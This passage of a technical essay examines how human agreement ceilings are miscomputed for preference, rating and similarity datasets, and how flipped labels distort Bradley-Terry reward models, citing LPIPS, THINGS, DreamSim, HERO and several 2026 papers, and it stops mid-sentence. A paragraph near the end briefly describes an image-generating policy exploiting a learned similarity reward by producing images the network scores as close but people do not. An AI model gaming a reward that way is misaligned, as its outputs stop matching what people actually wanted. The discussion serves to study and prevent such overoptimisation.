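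### Counting a rater's own vote

With several annotators, researchers can measure how well one person predicts the group, and many use this as a ceiling. The ceiling is easy to miscalculate. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two groups of five professional designers compare images from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. They describe their ceiling of 0.741 as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. But their formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so each designer's own vote counts towards the majority that designer is compared with.

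Five people flipping coins would average 0.69 on this measure, the share of votes on the winning side. They would split three to two 62.5% of the time, four to one 31.25% of the time, and agree completely the other 6.25%, so the average is 0.625 × 0.6 + 0.3125 × 0.8 + 0.0625 × 1. *TASTE* lists the same probabilities in its appendix, but a table in its main text gives the average as 0.625, which is the probability of a three-to-two split. The designers' 0.741 is therefore only about 5 points better than chance, though it seems 24 points better when compared with 0.5.

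To remove the error, each designer has to be compared with the other four alone, with half a point for a tie. On a unanimous pair, everyone scores 1. On a four-to-one pair, the four in the majority score 1 and the dissenter scores 0, for an average of 0.8. On a three-to-two pair, each of the three faces a tie among the others and scores a half, while each of the other two is outvoted and scores 0. That averages 0.3. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and three to two on 46.6%, so the corrected figure is

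0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.60

Coin-flippers score exactly 0.5 by this method, as they should.

The correction changes the verdict on the model that Zhu and colleagues trained. It matched the panel's majority on 61.1% of pairs, which they describe as about 13 points below the single-rater ceiling. In fact it predicted the panel about as well as a designer could. (The comparison is slightly generous to the model, whose target was a majority of five votes and so a little less noisy than a majority of four.)

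They also compare the model's 65.3% on unanimous pairs with a human standard of 100%. But the five designers agree completely on those pairs because the pairs were selected for unanimity, and a sixth designer might disagree. If all pairs were equally hard, a sixth designer would side with a unanimous panel only about 69% of the time. Much of the model's apparent failure on easy cases could be due to chance in the original votes.

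A model can score higher than a single designer does. The vote counts imply that two designers agreed on 57.6% of pairs, which puts the ceiling for predicting one designer's choice between 57.6% and 69.5%. The panels would be unanimous on 16.5% of pairs if all pairs were equally hard, and on 20.5% if some were obvious and the rest were coin flips. They were unanimous on 17.3%, which is closer to the first case. Working back from the vote counts narrows the ceiling to about 63% to 69%.

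### Listeners and clear majorities

Keeping only the pairs with a clear winner makes the same error worse. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tests software that rates the quality of synthetic speech. It reports a human ceiling for three collections of recordings, defined as the share of listeners who agree with the majority, counting only pairs with a clear majority. The ceiling was 0.887 for BVCC, which contains older systems with audible faults, 0.836 for SOMOS, and 0.764 for TTS-HP, which compares four commercial systems.

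TTS-HP has fifteen votes per pair. When Asonitis and colleagues randomly divided the fifteen listeners into two halves, the two halves' majorities agreed only 53% of the time, against 81% for BVCC. Agreement this low could still produce a ceiling of 76%, because random votes also produce majorities. If all fifteen listeners voted at random, an average of 60% of votes would go to the winning side across all pairs. The average would be 76% on pairs where at least eleven of the fifteen agreed, if that was the threshold for a clear majority.

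The 53% agreement between half-panels is much better evidence, because no listener's vote appears on both sides of the comparison, and it allows a more realistic ceiling. If all pairs were equally hard, two half-panels that agree 53% of the time would each be right about 62% of the time, and the full panel of fifteen would be right about 68% of the time, which would be the ceiling. If a few pairs were obvious and the rest were coin flips, the ceiling would be 53%. The best single program reached 52.8%, and choosing the longer clip reached 52.4%. Both scores are far below a ceiling of 76%, either because the methods failed badly or possibly because TTS-HP contains almost nothing for a predictor to find.

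Split halves can also lead to the opposite mistake, making a model seem to have reached the ceiling too soon. *UrbanAlign* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) predicts which of two street photographs people will find safer, livelier, more beautiful, wealthier, more boring or more depressing. Human split-half agreement ranged from 78% to 87% across the six categories. For safety, it was 81.8% and the model scored 81.6%, which the paper counts as matching the human ceiling. In the other categories, the model scored 9 to 18 points below human agreement.

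But the rate at which two halves agree is only a lower bound on the highest score a model can reach. If all pairs were equally hard, a perfect predictor of one half's verdict would score 90% on safety, and between 87% and 93% across the six categories. The safety model might therefore have 8 points left to gain, but each category's accuracy has a margin of error of 5 to 10 points, so the test can't establish whether it does.

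### Estimating a ceiling from few annotators

Most datasets have far fewer votes than TTS-HP, so estimating p for each item from its votes is risky. When three people judge a pair and each is equally likely to pick either option, at least two must agree. The winning side gets 75% of the votes on average, even though the true p is 50%. A ceiling calculated this way will be too high, and the model will seem to have more room for improvement than it does.

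Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, examined how much the estimated limit on accuracy depends on the method used. The main dataset was GoEmotions, in which an average of 3.4 people labelled the emotion in each short text. With seven emotion categories, estimates of the lowest possible error ranged from 25.8% to 39.1% depending on the method, which corresponds to a highest possible accuracy of 61% to 74%. Treating some of the disagreement as annotator error lowered the estimated minimum error to 19.7%.

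The same uncertainty affects any claim about how much of a classifier's error comes from human disagreement. Individual estimates ranged from 38% to 103%, and 103% would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible predictor. Inoshita concludes only that at least a third of a typical classifier's errors are unavoidable, because this was the only claim that held under every method.

Two of the paper's precautions carry over easily to preference data. It splits each item's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the ceiling and the other for scoring the model, so that chance patterns in the votes can't affect both. It also distinguishes between the ceilings for predicting one random annotator, a majority vote and the full spread of opinion. The mistake in *TripScore* was to confuse the first two.

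### Ceilings for ratings

Some datasets contain ratings on a scale instead of choices between two outputs, and researchers usually report the correlation between a model's scores and the average rating. The ceiling then depends on the reliability of the average, which is the correlation between the averages of two independent panels of the same size. If each average is a true value plus independent error, reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the true values. A perfect predictor would output the true values themselves, and these correlate with the averages at the square root of the reliability:

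ceiling = √reliability

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how reliability rises with the number of raters. If one person's ratings have reliability ρ, the average of k people's ratings has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,669 ratings of how safe 494 street images looked, or about 7.4 per image. They report a noise ceiling of 0.737. Squaring it gives a reliability of 0.54 for the average rating. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse gives 0.14 for a single rating, so one person's rating of an image predicts another person's very poorly. Doubling the number of ratings would raise the reliability to 2 × 0.54 / (1 + 0.54), or 0.70, and the ceiling to 0.84.

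Researchers often use the same formula with k = 2 to estimate the reliability of a full panel from the correlation between its two halves. In this example, two half-panels would correlate at about 0.37. Taking the square root of 0.37 without first applying the formula would give a ceiling of 0.61, which is too low because the model's scores are compared with the average of the whole panel.

The model's correlation with the ratings was 0.262. Dividing that by the ceiling gives an estimated correlation of 0.36 with the true values, so rater noise explains only a small part of the weak result. A second version of the system had scored 44% better on a standard benchmark, but its correlation with local raters' ratings was no higher, at 0.250. Both versions were so far below the ceiling that noisy ratings didn't stop the second from improving.

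An error that every rater shares, such as marking down streets photographed in the rain, counts as reliability in this calculation.

### When a model scores above the ceiling

When a reward model scores above a supposed ceiling, the usual explanation is that the ceiling was only an agreement rate or one person's accuracy. Inoshita cites simulations from 2022 showing that agreement between annotators is not an upper bound on a model's performance, which follows from the formulas above. In a dataset where annotators agree 72.6% of the time, a reward model can score 80% against single labels just by being more consistent than the annotators, because fatigue and misclicks don't affect its judgements.

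In the speech tests, two programs that rate speech quality, SCOREQ (0.909) and UTMOS (0.892), scored above the human ceiling of 0.887 on BVCC. That ceiling measures how often one listener agrees with the majority, so a program that rates more consistently than one listener could exceed it without having seen the test clips. The test material may also have leaked into training. UTMOS was built for the 2022 competition that BVCC comes from, so it may have trained on some of the same clips.

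A score above the top of the range is more suspicious. If annotators agree 72.6% of the time, no predictor should score above 83.6% against single labels, apart from sampling error. Inoshita treats any higher score as a sign of leaked test labels, an underestimated ceiling or a mismatch between the agreement and accuracy measurements, never as evidence of superhuman performance. A mismatch can arise if a developer measured agreement on harder pairs than those in the test, or if the model can guess who is judging, for instance because each annotator handled a different topic.

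Some proposed thresholds for treating a score as suspect are too low. Zhu and colleagues set theirs at 0.78 on their data because they reason that an ideal predictor would score 0.767, getting every four-to-one and five-to-nil pair right and half of the three-to-two pairs. But a three-to-two vote is weak evidence of what designers in general prefer, and doesn't show that they are evenly divided. If all pairs were equally hard, a perfect predictor would match the five-vote majority 83% of the time. A score of 0.80 would be a good reason to look for leakage, but it wouldn't prove that there was any.

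The best test for leaked labels is to collect new labels on the same pairs. If a reward model matches 90% of the recorded labels but only 80% of labels from new annotators, it has probably memorised the recorded ones. A model that is just more consistent than a person will match both sets equally well.

The model's score should also rise when it is measured against a majority vote instead of single labels. If all pairs are equally hard, the model that scores 80% against single labels should score about 88% against the majority of three new annotators, while another annotator would score 79%. If the model's score doesn't rise, either most pairs are obvious or split annotators about evenly, or the model's advantage came from something in the original labels that new annotators don't share.

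Neither test can expose a bias that the model shares with all the annotators, such as a preference for long answers. The developer can detect such a bias only by having the pairs judged again by people who have more time and can check facts. A model that is more consistent than the annotators and doesn't share their biases should match these careful labels better than it matched the hurried ones. If it matches them worse, part of its accuracy on the hurried labels came from reproducing the annotators' mistakes.

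## Learned similarity measures and human similarity judgements

Many of the same problems arise when people judge which items are similar instead of which is better. A model learns distances between items from people's answers, and researchers then compare its predictions with human judgements that contain mistakes, near-ties and real differences of opinion. Some developers have also used learned distances as rewards, although two similar items can both be of poor quality.

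### The two main tasks

In the two-alternative task, a person sees a reference item and two others, and picks the one more like the reference. In the odd-one-out task, the person sees three items and picks the one that least belongs, which amounts to choosing the other two as the most similar pair.

To predict the answers, a model needs a distance d between any two items. Usually a neural network turns each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and d measures how far apart two embeddings are. Roads and Love (2020), in *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, turn distance into similarity with a formula based on psychological theory:

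s(x, y) = exp(−β × d(x, y))

The constant β sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The model then assumes that people choose each option with a probability proportional to its similarity. With a reference R, this gives

P(A chosen over B) = s(R, A) / (s(R, A) + s(R, B))

which is the same as 1 / (1 + exp(−β(d(R, B) − d(R, A)))). This is the Bradley-Terry model with −β × d(R, A) as the reward for A. In the odd-one-out task, three pairs compete:

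P(C is the odd one out) = s(A, B) / (s(A, B) + s(A, C) + s(B, C))

Suppose β is 5, A and B are 0.2 apart, A and C are 0.5 apart, and B and C are 0.6 apart. If A is the reference, the model predicts that 82% of people will choose B over C as more similar to A. With no reference, it predicts that 74% will pick C as the odd one out, 16% B and 10% A. Training adjusts the distances to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, just as reward model training adjusts the rewards.

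One set of distances can't always represent what people mean by "similar". In Roads and Love's example, a beer bottle resembles cigarettes because both are age-restricted, and it resembles a soda because both are drinks. If the beer is 0.2 from each, the cigarettes and the soda can be at most 0.4 apart, however little people think they have in common. The other items shown also affect which resemblance people notice.

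### How close models come to human judgements

The best-known distance for images is LPIPS, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. For their dataset, BAPPS, people saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. LPIPS compares the internal activations of an image-recognition network, weighted to fit these choices. It matched about 70% of human judgements on the test set, against 63% for comparing pixel by pixel. People scored 73.9%, which seems to leave a gap of about 4 points.

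That human score is calculated from five votes per item as p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of votes for one option. This counts each voter as agreeing with themselves, so five people tossing coins would score 60% on average. Removing the self-agreement lowers the human score from 73.9% to 67.4%. The highest score a metric could reach is between 67.4% and 79.5%, depending on how difficulty varies across items. LPIPS was therefore slightly better than another person at predicting one person's choice, and its room for improvement may have been anywhere from almost nothing to 10 points.

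THINGS is the standard dataset for odd-one-out judgements, in which people pick the object least like the other two in a triplet. In 2020 Hebart, Zheng and colleagues published 1.46 million of these judgements on photographs of 1,854 everyday objects, in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*. Their model described each object with 49 numbers and predicted 64.6% of new choices, where guessing would get 33.3%. They put the ceiling at 67.2%, the average share of people who gave the most popular answer, so the model covered 92% of the distance between guessing and the ceiling. Two people would agree less often than 67.2%, and only about half the time if all triplets were equally hard and the minority votes were evenly split.

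This model stores a position for each of its 1,854 objects and cannot place a new one. A reward model has to score outputs that nobody has judged, so it needs a network that takes the image as input, and these networks have matched human judgements less closely.

Roads and Love measured that difference on a much larger set of images. ImageNet-HSJ covers the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition. In each trial, participants saw one image surrounded by eight others and picked the most similar, then the second most similar. The researchers used 384,277 trials from 5,572 people to fit a position for every image. They then split each trial into 13 two-alternative comparisons, since the first choice beat seven images and the second choice beat six.

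The fitted positions got 80.7% of these comparisons right, and the best image-recognition network, ResNet-50, got 75.2%. For an initial set of 1,000 images, the figures were 81.7% and 70.9%. The fitted scores serve as a substitute for a human agreement rate here, and they are probably a little too high because the positions were fitted to the same trials. Roads and Love expect that testing on unseen trials would make little difference. Their expectation is more convincing for the 1,000 images than for the full set, where two embeddings fitted to the same data produced similarities that correlated at only 0.62.

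The choice of distance mattered as much as the choice of network. VGG16, an older network, scored 63.1% on the full set with straight-line distance and 74.4% with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two embeddings. A network can therefore score low because the researcher chose the wrong formula, even when its embeddings contain the right information.

The networks in that test date from the 2010s, but newer ones still vary widely. Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, tested eight trained image encoders. Seven correlated with human similarity judgements at 0.39 to 0.70 on two datasets, compared with 0.11 for a network with random weights. The size of the remaining gap between the encoders and people depends on how reliable the human data are.

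A more direct way to close the gap is to train networks on similarity judgements. AligNet, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues published in 2025, extends a limited number of human judgements to many more images. They fitted an existing network to the THINGS data, used it to generate odd-one-out choices for a large number of ImageNet images, and trained other networks on those choices. They then tested the networks on new human judgements at several levels of detail. On the coarsest distinctions, the trained networks matched people's choices more often than people matched each other. This doesn't require special insight, because the highest achievable match rate is usually above the rate at which people agree. The generated choices also reproduce the first network's errors, and training on more of them won't correct those errors.

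### A face-similarity study from 2026

In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) measured how far six models were from the ceiling for predicting human judgements of face similarity. Each of 864 participants saw six pairs of faces at a time and arranged the pairs by how different the two faces looked. They completed 12 such trials and then repeated them, in random order. Twelve people judged each set of faces. To estimate the ceiling, the researchers tested how well the average ranking of eleven participants predicted the ranking of the twelfth, so that no one's own ranking was used to predict it.

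The six networks had the same architecture but different training, and none had learned from human similarity judgements. Half of the face sets were random. For the other half, Guo and colleagues adjusted the faces by computer until the models differed as much as possible in which pairs they rated most alike. The table gives each model's distance below the ceiling for front-facing synthetic faces and for all conditions combined. The combined figure also includes synthetic faces turned to the side and realistic generated portraits.

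| What the network learned to do | Random frontal faces | Optimised frontal faces | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify objects in photographs | 0.202 | 0.275 | 0.443 |
| Identify people in photographs | 0.147 | 0.292 | 0.456 |
| Recover the shape, texture, pose and lighting of synthetic faces | 0.158 | 0.246 | 0.462 |
| Reconstruct photographs of faces | 0.140 | 0.277 | 0.487 |
| Identify synthetic faces | 0.185 | 0.377 | 0.501 |
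| Reconstruct synthetic faces | 0.189 | 0.501 | 0.591 |

No model was significantly better than any other on random frontal faces, but on the optimised faces, the network that had learned to reconstruct synthetic faces fell far behind the rest. Random pairs had seldom exposed its weaknesses. However, optimising didn't widen every gap. On faces turned to the side, the best model was 0.501 below the ceiling for random pairs and 0.471 below it for optimised ones.

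These gaps are in units of Fisher's z, a transformation that stretches correlations near 1, so they can't be read as differences in correlation. With only six pairs to rank, the transformation gives great weight to perfect answers. The exact order scores 7.25 under the paper's method, and swapping two neighbouring pairs lowers the score to 1.76. A gap of 0.443 could therefore arise if the human average got the exact order on 8% more trials than the model and made one such swap less often.

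### Discarding contested items

DreamSim scored much higher than any of these models, mostly because it was tested on easier questions. Fu, Tamir and colleagues released it in 2023, along with a dataset of computer-generated image triplets, each made up of a reference image and two alternatives. They started with about 100,000 triplets and collected votes in rounds, dropping a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed. About 20,000 triplets remained, with around seven unanimous votes each. They trained DreamSim on part of this set, and it matched the human choice on 96% of the held-out test triplets.

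Keeping only the triplets that people agree on raises the ceiling, which is the highest accuracy any model could reach, and it also raises a model's score even if the model hasn't improved. If half the triplets in a set are obvious to everyone and people split evenly on the rest, the ceiling is 75%. A model that is right on 96% of the obvious triplets scores 73%, only 2 points below the ceiling. Collecting seven votes on each triplet and keeping only the unanimous ones removes nearly all the evenly split triplets. The ceiling for predicting a new person's choice then rises to 99%, and the same model scores 95%. Its score is 22 points higher, but its distance from the ceiling has doubled to 4 points.

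A filtered test is good for finding a model's obvious mistakes. But DreamSim's 96% can't be compared with LPIPS's 70% on BAPPS, and neither figure predicts accuracy on the pairs a policy produces late in training, when many outputs are similar in quality.

Filtering also discards information that a model could learn from. In *Not All the Same*, Berns, Volz and colleagues (2024) had 456 people compare levels from the video games Candy Crush Saga and The Legend of Zelda. They deliberately kept the disagreements, and they criticise DreamSim's selection for turning the task into an easy binary decision. A model can learn from split votes how much closer one item is than the other, just as a reward model learns the size of a reward gap from dissenting votes.

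Discarding participants, like discarding items, can make the remaining judgements look more reliable than those of the general population. Guo and colleagues excluded 253 participants for failing at least one of three checks, such as finishing too quickly or ranking the same faces inconsistently the second time. In some trials, Roads and Love included a mirror image of the central picture among the eight options, and they dropped sessions in which participants too often failed to choose it. The mirror-image check is safer because it has a right answer. A consistency check can also remove careful people who found the faces hard to tell apart, which inflates the apparent reliability of the judgements that remain.

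### From similarity to reward

*HERO* is a method for training an image generator with a few hundred human labels. Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*, used it on Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator. In each round, the generator produces a batch of images for one prompt. A person marks each image as good or bad and picks the best of the good ones. A small network then learns an embedding in which good images are closer to the best image than bad ones are. For one good and one bad image, the loss is

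loss = max(0, 0.5 + sim(best, bad) − sim(best, good))

where sim is cosine similarity. If the good image's similarity to the best is 0.8 and the bad image's is 0.5, the loss is 0.2, and it reaches zero when the good image leads by 0.5. (The paper prints the two similarities the other way round, which would push good images away from the best one and is presumably a slip.) The reward for each image is its similarity to the best image, which is at most 1.

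The person labels images by quality, not similarity, and the network turns those labels into distances. This gives the policy more to learn from than the labels alone, because two good images can receive different rewards. On a prompt for a narcissus by a spring with its reflection in the water, HERO succeeded on 91% of 200 test images. A version with a reward of 1 for good images and 0 for bad ones succeeded on 78%, and one that measured similarity to the average good image succeeded on 82%. Sampling error in the test images is too small to explain the gap between 91% and 78%, but results also vary between training runs, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across three runs on another prompt.

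HERO needs little feedback. When asked for a hand, the generator drew a normal one 34.2% of the time after 1,152 labels, about the same as an earlier method with 5,000. HERO also did better than a general-purpose reward model on requests that go against common taste. For mountains seen from a train window, HERO succeeded 99.5% of the time. Training on PickScore, a reward model fitted to 584,000 preference pairs, gave 37.5%, slightly below the untrained generator's 41.2%. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest this is because people usually prefer a landscape without a window in the way. In the main tests, the person who labelled the training images also judged the results, so HERO's scores partly reflect how well it learned one person's standard.

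Researchers have also used similarity judgements to learn the features that go into a robot's reward. In *SIRL*, published in 2023, Bobu, Liu and colleagues showed people three robot movements and asked which two were most similar. They trained a network to learn an embedding from the answers, then used preference comparisons to fit a reward to the embedding. If the embedding has five dimensions and the reward is a weighted sum of them, the preferences only have to determine five weights. The harder part is identifying what people notice about a movement, such as how close the arm passes to a laptop, and the network has already learned this from the similarity judgements. The same embedding can also be used for people who want different things.

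### Structure without direction

The robot example depends on similarity judgements recording differences that preferences leave out. Preferences place every output on one scale, so two equally good answers get the same score even if one is a poem and the other a table. Because similarity judgements distinguish such answers, they help a developer notice that a policy has started writing the same answer repeatedly.

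Similarity judgements don't show which movements people prefer. Suppose three movements pass 10, 20 and 30 centimetres from a laptop. People might judge the first and third equally different from the second, whether they want the arm near the laptop or far away. Reversing the sign of the reward would leave every similarity judgement unchanged, so the direction of preference has to come from another source. HERO gets it from its good and bad labels.

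Measuring quality by similarity to one good example also limits what the policy can achieve. For example, if the best image in a batch deserves 7 out of 10, a near-copy might have a similarity of 0.98 to it, while a much better image in a different style might have 0.60. Best-of-n sampling would choose the near-copy. HERO partly avoids this by having a person choose a new best image every round, but the person can't choose a better image until the policy happens to generate one. HERO also starts new images from the random noise that produced earlier good ones. When Hiranaka and colleagues used only the noise behind the single best image, early training became less stable, and they warn that the generator can settle on an inferior result. Even with a mixture of starting points, the images were slightly less diverse than the original generator's.

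A single example also doesn't show which of its features matter. Two people, one who liked green scenery and one who liked snow, each trained HERO on the mountain prompt. When given a different prompt about a hiker, the first person's generator still produced green mountains and the second's still produced snowy ones. Both people did have those tastes, but the reward would have encouraged snow just as strongly if the best image had contained it only by chance.

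People resolve this ambiguity by looking at what several examples have in common. Vera reanalysed experiments in which 520 adults learned made-up words from pictures and then chose what else each word could name. After three narrow examples, such as three Dalmatians, they extended the word to only 1.1% of the pictures from the rest of the broad category, such as other kinds of animal. After three broad examples, such as three different animals, they extended it to 77.5%. The average distance from the examples to these pictures differed only modestly between the two cases. In an exploratory test, Vera also gave artificial learners a fixed limit on how far a picture could be from the examples. The best learner's rate of extending the word to these pictures rose by 67 percentage points from narrow to broad examples, compared with 76 for adults, so distance accounted for most but not all of the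 change in that test.

Optimisation adds another danger, because a policy rewarded for closeness will find images that are close by the network's measure but not to people, which is a form of overoptimisation. In the face study, the weakest model's gap on frontal faces grew from 0.189 in random tests to 0.501 once the faces were optimised, which suggests how much random tests can miss. Guo and colleagues were searching for disagreement between models and kept the images looking like faces, whereas a policy maximises one model's score and may have no such restriction. HERO has some protection because it computes rewards only for images that the person has just labelled. If a developer trained the embedding once and then ran the policy for thousands of steps, nobody would be checking whether the images it scored as close still looked alike.

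## Training a reward model on noisy comparisons

Randomly flipped labels push a reward model's scores closer together and raise the number of comparisons it needs. They rarely change which output scores higher if fewer than half the labels are flipped. Flips that are more common on some kinds of pair do more damage, because they can make the model learn the wrong order no matter how much data it has. Most methods for training on noisy labels handle random flips well but handle flips concentrated on certain kinds of pair poorly.

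### What random flips do to the scores

Suppose every recorded comparison has the same chance e of being the reverse of the annotator's real judgement. If a share p of judgements favour output A over output B, the share of labels favouring A is

q = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)

which rearranges to

q − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

When e is below 50%, q is above 50% whenever p is, so most labels still favour the right output. But the majority is smaller, and the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores depends on the size of the majority, so the model learns a gap of log(q / (1 − q)) instead of the true gap of log(p / (1 − p)).

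If the true reward gap between A and B is 4, 98.2% of judgements favour A. When 20% of the labels are flipped, only 78.9% favour A, and the learned gap is 1.32. At the same flip rate, a true gap of 1 gives a learned gap of 0.57.

| True gap | Learned with 10% flips | Learned with 20% flips | Learned with 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
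| No limit (everyone prefers A) | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Small gaps shrink to about 1 − 2e times their original size. Large gaps shrink by much more, because even an obvious winner gets only a share 1 − e of the labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Wang and colleagues cited earlier, checked the last row by simulation in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. With a single pair whose winner everyone prefers, an ordinary reward model's predicted probability for that winner converged to 1 − e.

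The shrinking does not harm best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, a developer could compensate by lowering β if every gap shrank by the same factor, but uneven shrinking is harder to undo. When 20% of labels are flipped, an output 4 points worse than the best scores 1.32 points below it, and one 2 points worse scores 0.99 below it, so the policy gains little by producing the mediocre output instead of the terrible one.

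Uneven shrinking can reverse the order of outputs that annotators never compared directly. Suppose the true scores are 4 for A, 3 for B, 1.5 for D and 0 for C, and annotators compare A with C, B with D, and D with C. With 20% of the labels flipped, the model places A 1.32 above C. It learns a gap of 0.80 for each of the other two pairs, which places B 1.61 above C and therefore above A. Most preference datasets compare each output with only one other, so nearly all rankings are indirect. A real network also gives similar outputs similar scores, which should reduce the effect, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

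### The cost in data

Flips shrink the majority but leave the random variation in the labels about the same. The standard error of a share measured on n labels is roughly 0.5/√n when the share is near one half. To keep the majority equally many standard errors from 50%, a developer has to multiply the number of labels by

1 / (1 − 2e)²

Randomly flipping labels multiplies the number needed to establish a majority preference by about 1.6 when 10% are flipped, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. For example, it takes about 100 clean labels to establish a 60% majority with a margin of two standard errors. With 20% flips, the majority falls to 56% and the same margin takes 280 labels. With 40% flips, it falls to 52% and the same margin takes 2,500 labels.

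If all pairs are equally hard, (1 − 2e)² equals 2A − 1, where e is each annotator's error rate and A is the rate at which two annotators agree. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time, so on that assumption, training on their labels would take 2.2 times as many comparisons as training on error-free labels.

The formula is only a rough guide. It describes the labels needed to find out which output is better on close pairs. Learning the size of a large gap takes far more. For a true gap of 4, flipping 20% of labels multiplies the number needed by about 26. Clean labels on such a pair nearly all agree, so the estimate of the gap depends on the few that disagree, and these are hard to tell apart from flipped labels. The formula also leaves out memorisation. A large network that passes over the same data many times can learn each flipped label individually.

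### How performance falls as flips increase

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how preference noise affects a trained policy. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. DPO treats β × log(π/π₀) as an output's reward and fits it to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, so flipped comparisons should distort this reward in the same way as they distort a separate reward model's.

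The policy was T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, and the tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying in the Anthropic dialogues. For each prompt, the untrained policy wrote eight outputs, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. A much larger model, trained on human comparisons, served as the gold reward and labelled every pair. The researchers then added errors to the labels at rates from 5% to 50%, trained a policy on each set of labels, and counted how often the gold reward preferred that policy's outputs to the untrained policy's.

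Below 30% noise, every 10 points of extra noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise the trained policy still won more than half the time, and at 50% it did slightly worse than the untrained one.

The loss of effective data explains much of this shape. With 30% of labels flipped, a dataset is as informative as a clean one 16% of its size, and language models usually lose little when their training data shrinks by that much. The figure falls to 4% at 40% flips, 1% at 45%, and zero at 50%. The exact numbers are specific to small models from 2024 and to a test in which the gold reward both supplied the correct labels and scored the results.

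In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a newer reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, on HelpSteer2 comparisons labelled on a seven-level scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They replaced some labels with levels drawn at random, then measured the model's accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of test pairs with known answers.

| Labels replaced at random | Labels now pointing the wrong way | Accuracy |
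|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 |

Randomising half the labels is much milder than flipping half of them, which would leave no information. A random draw from seven levels points the right way three times in seven, points the wrong way three times in seven, and gives a tie one time in seven. Randomising half the labels therefore reverses only 21% of those that had a direction and turns another 7% into ties. The share of right labels still exceeds the share of wrong ones by 50 percentage points, as it would with 25% of labels flipped, so the fall from 0.843 to 0.757 should be compared with other results at 25%.

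The accuracies are also noisier than the smooth decline suggests. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, accuracy rose from 0.619 with half the labels randomised to 0.724 with three quarters randomised, which can only be luck or a quirk of the test.

Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels up or down by one level at random. Accuracy was 0.846 even when they did this to every label. But a one-level move never reverses a preference. At worst, it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. The result therefore shows that the model tolerates imprecise ratings of strength, but not whether it tolerates wrong choices.

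### Flips that depend on the pair

Some variation between pairs is harmless. If annotators err mostly on close pairs, in the way that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, every gap between scores shrinks by the same factor. In one of Gao and colleagues' three kinds of noise, the probability of preferring A was the logistic function of (r(A) − r(B)) / γ, so a larger γ produced more errors. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these labels would learn the gold scores divided by γ, which preserves their order and proportions.

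A reward model can get the order of quality gaps wrong when the flip rate depends on something other than the size of the gap. Suppose labels are flipped 35% of the time for a pair with a true gap of 4, because checking the answer takes specialist knowledge, and 5% of the time for a pair with a true gap of 1. The model learns gaps of 0.60 and 0.89 respectively, so the larger difference in quality appears to be the smaller one.

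On some pairs the flip rate may be above 50%. For example, a quarter of the pairs might set a long wrong answer against a short correct one, and hurried annotators might choose the wrong one 65% of the time, but err only 5% of the time on the other pairs. The average flip rate would be only 20%, but the model would learn to prefer the wrong answer on a quarter of the pairs, and more labels would strengthen that preference. The formula for the extra data needed to offset noise doesn't apply to systematic errors like this.

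Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, try to extend the theory to one-sided noise, such as an annotator who favours GPT-4's outputs over GPT-3's regardless of quality. They argue that randomly swapping the two outputs turns one-sided noise into uniform noise at the average error rate. Their proof requires the annotator to err less than half the time, whichever output is better. An annotator who always picks GPT-4's output is wrong on every pair where GPT-3's is better, and swapping cannot recover the right answer for those pairs. They also acknowledge that real annotators err more often when responses are similar, but their analysis does not account for this.

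### Label smoothing and corrected losses

Several remedies for noisy comparisons change the training loss. Let Δ be the reward model's score for the chosen output minus its score for the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen output is preferred is P(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), and the usual loss is loss(Δ) = −log P(Δ).

Label smoothing trains on a mixture of the recorded label and its reverse:

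(1 − s) × loss(Δ) + s × loss(−Δ)

With the smoothing parameter s at 0.2, a single label can push the score gap to at most 1.39, so the network can't drive scores to extremes by memorising labels. But smoothing acts like additional label flips, so it doesn't correct for the existing ones. If 20% of the labels are already wrong, smoothing at 0.2 raises the effective flip rate to 32%, and the learned gap for a true gap of 4 falls from 1.32 to 0.72.

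To undo the shrinking, a developer can put the flips into the model's prediction:

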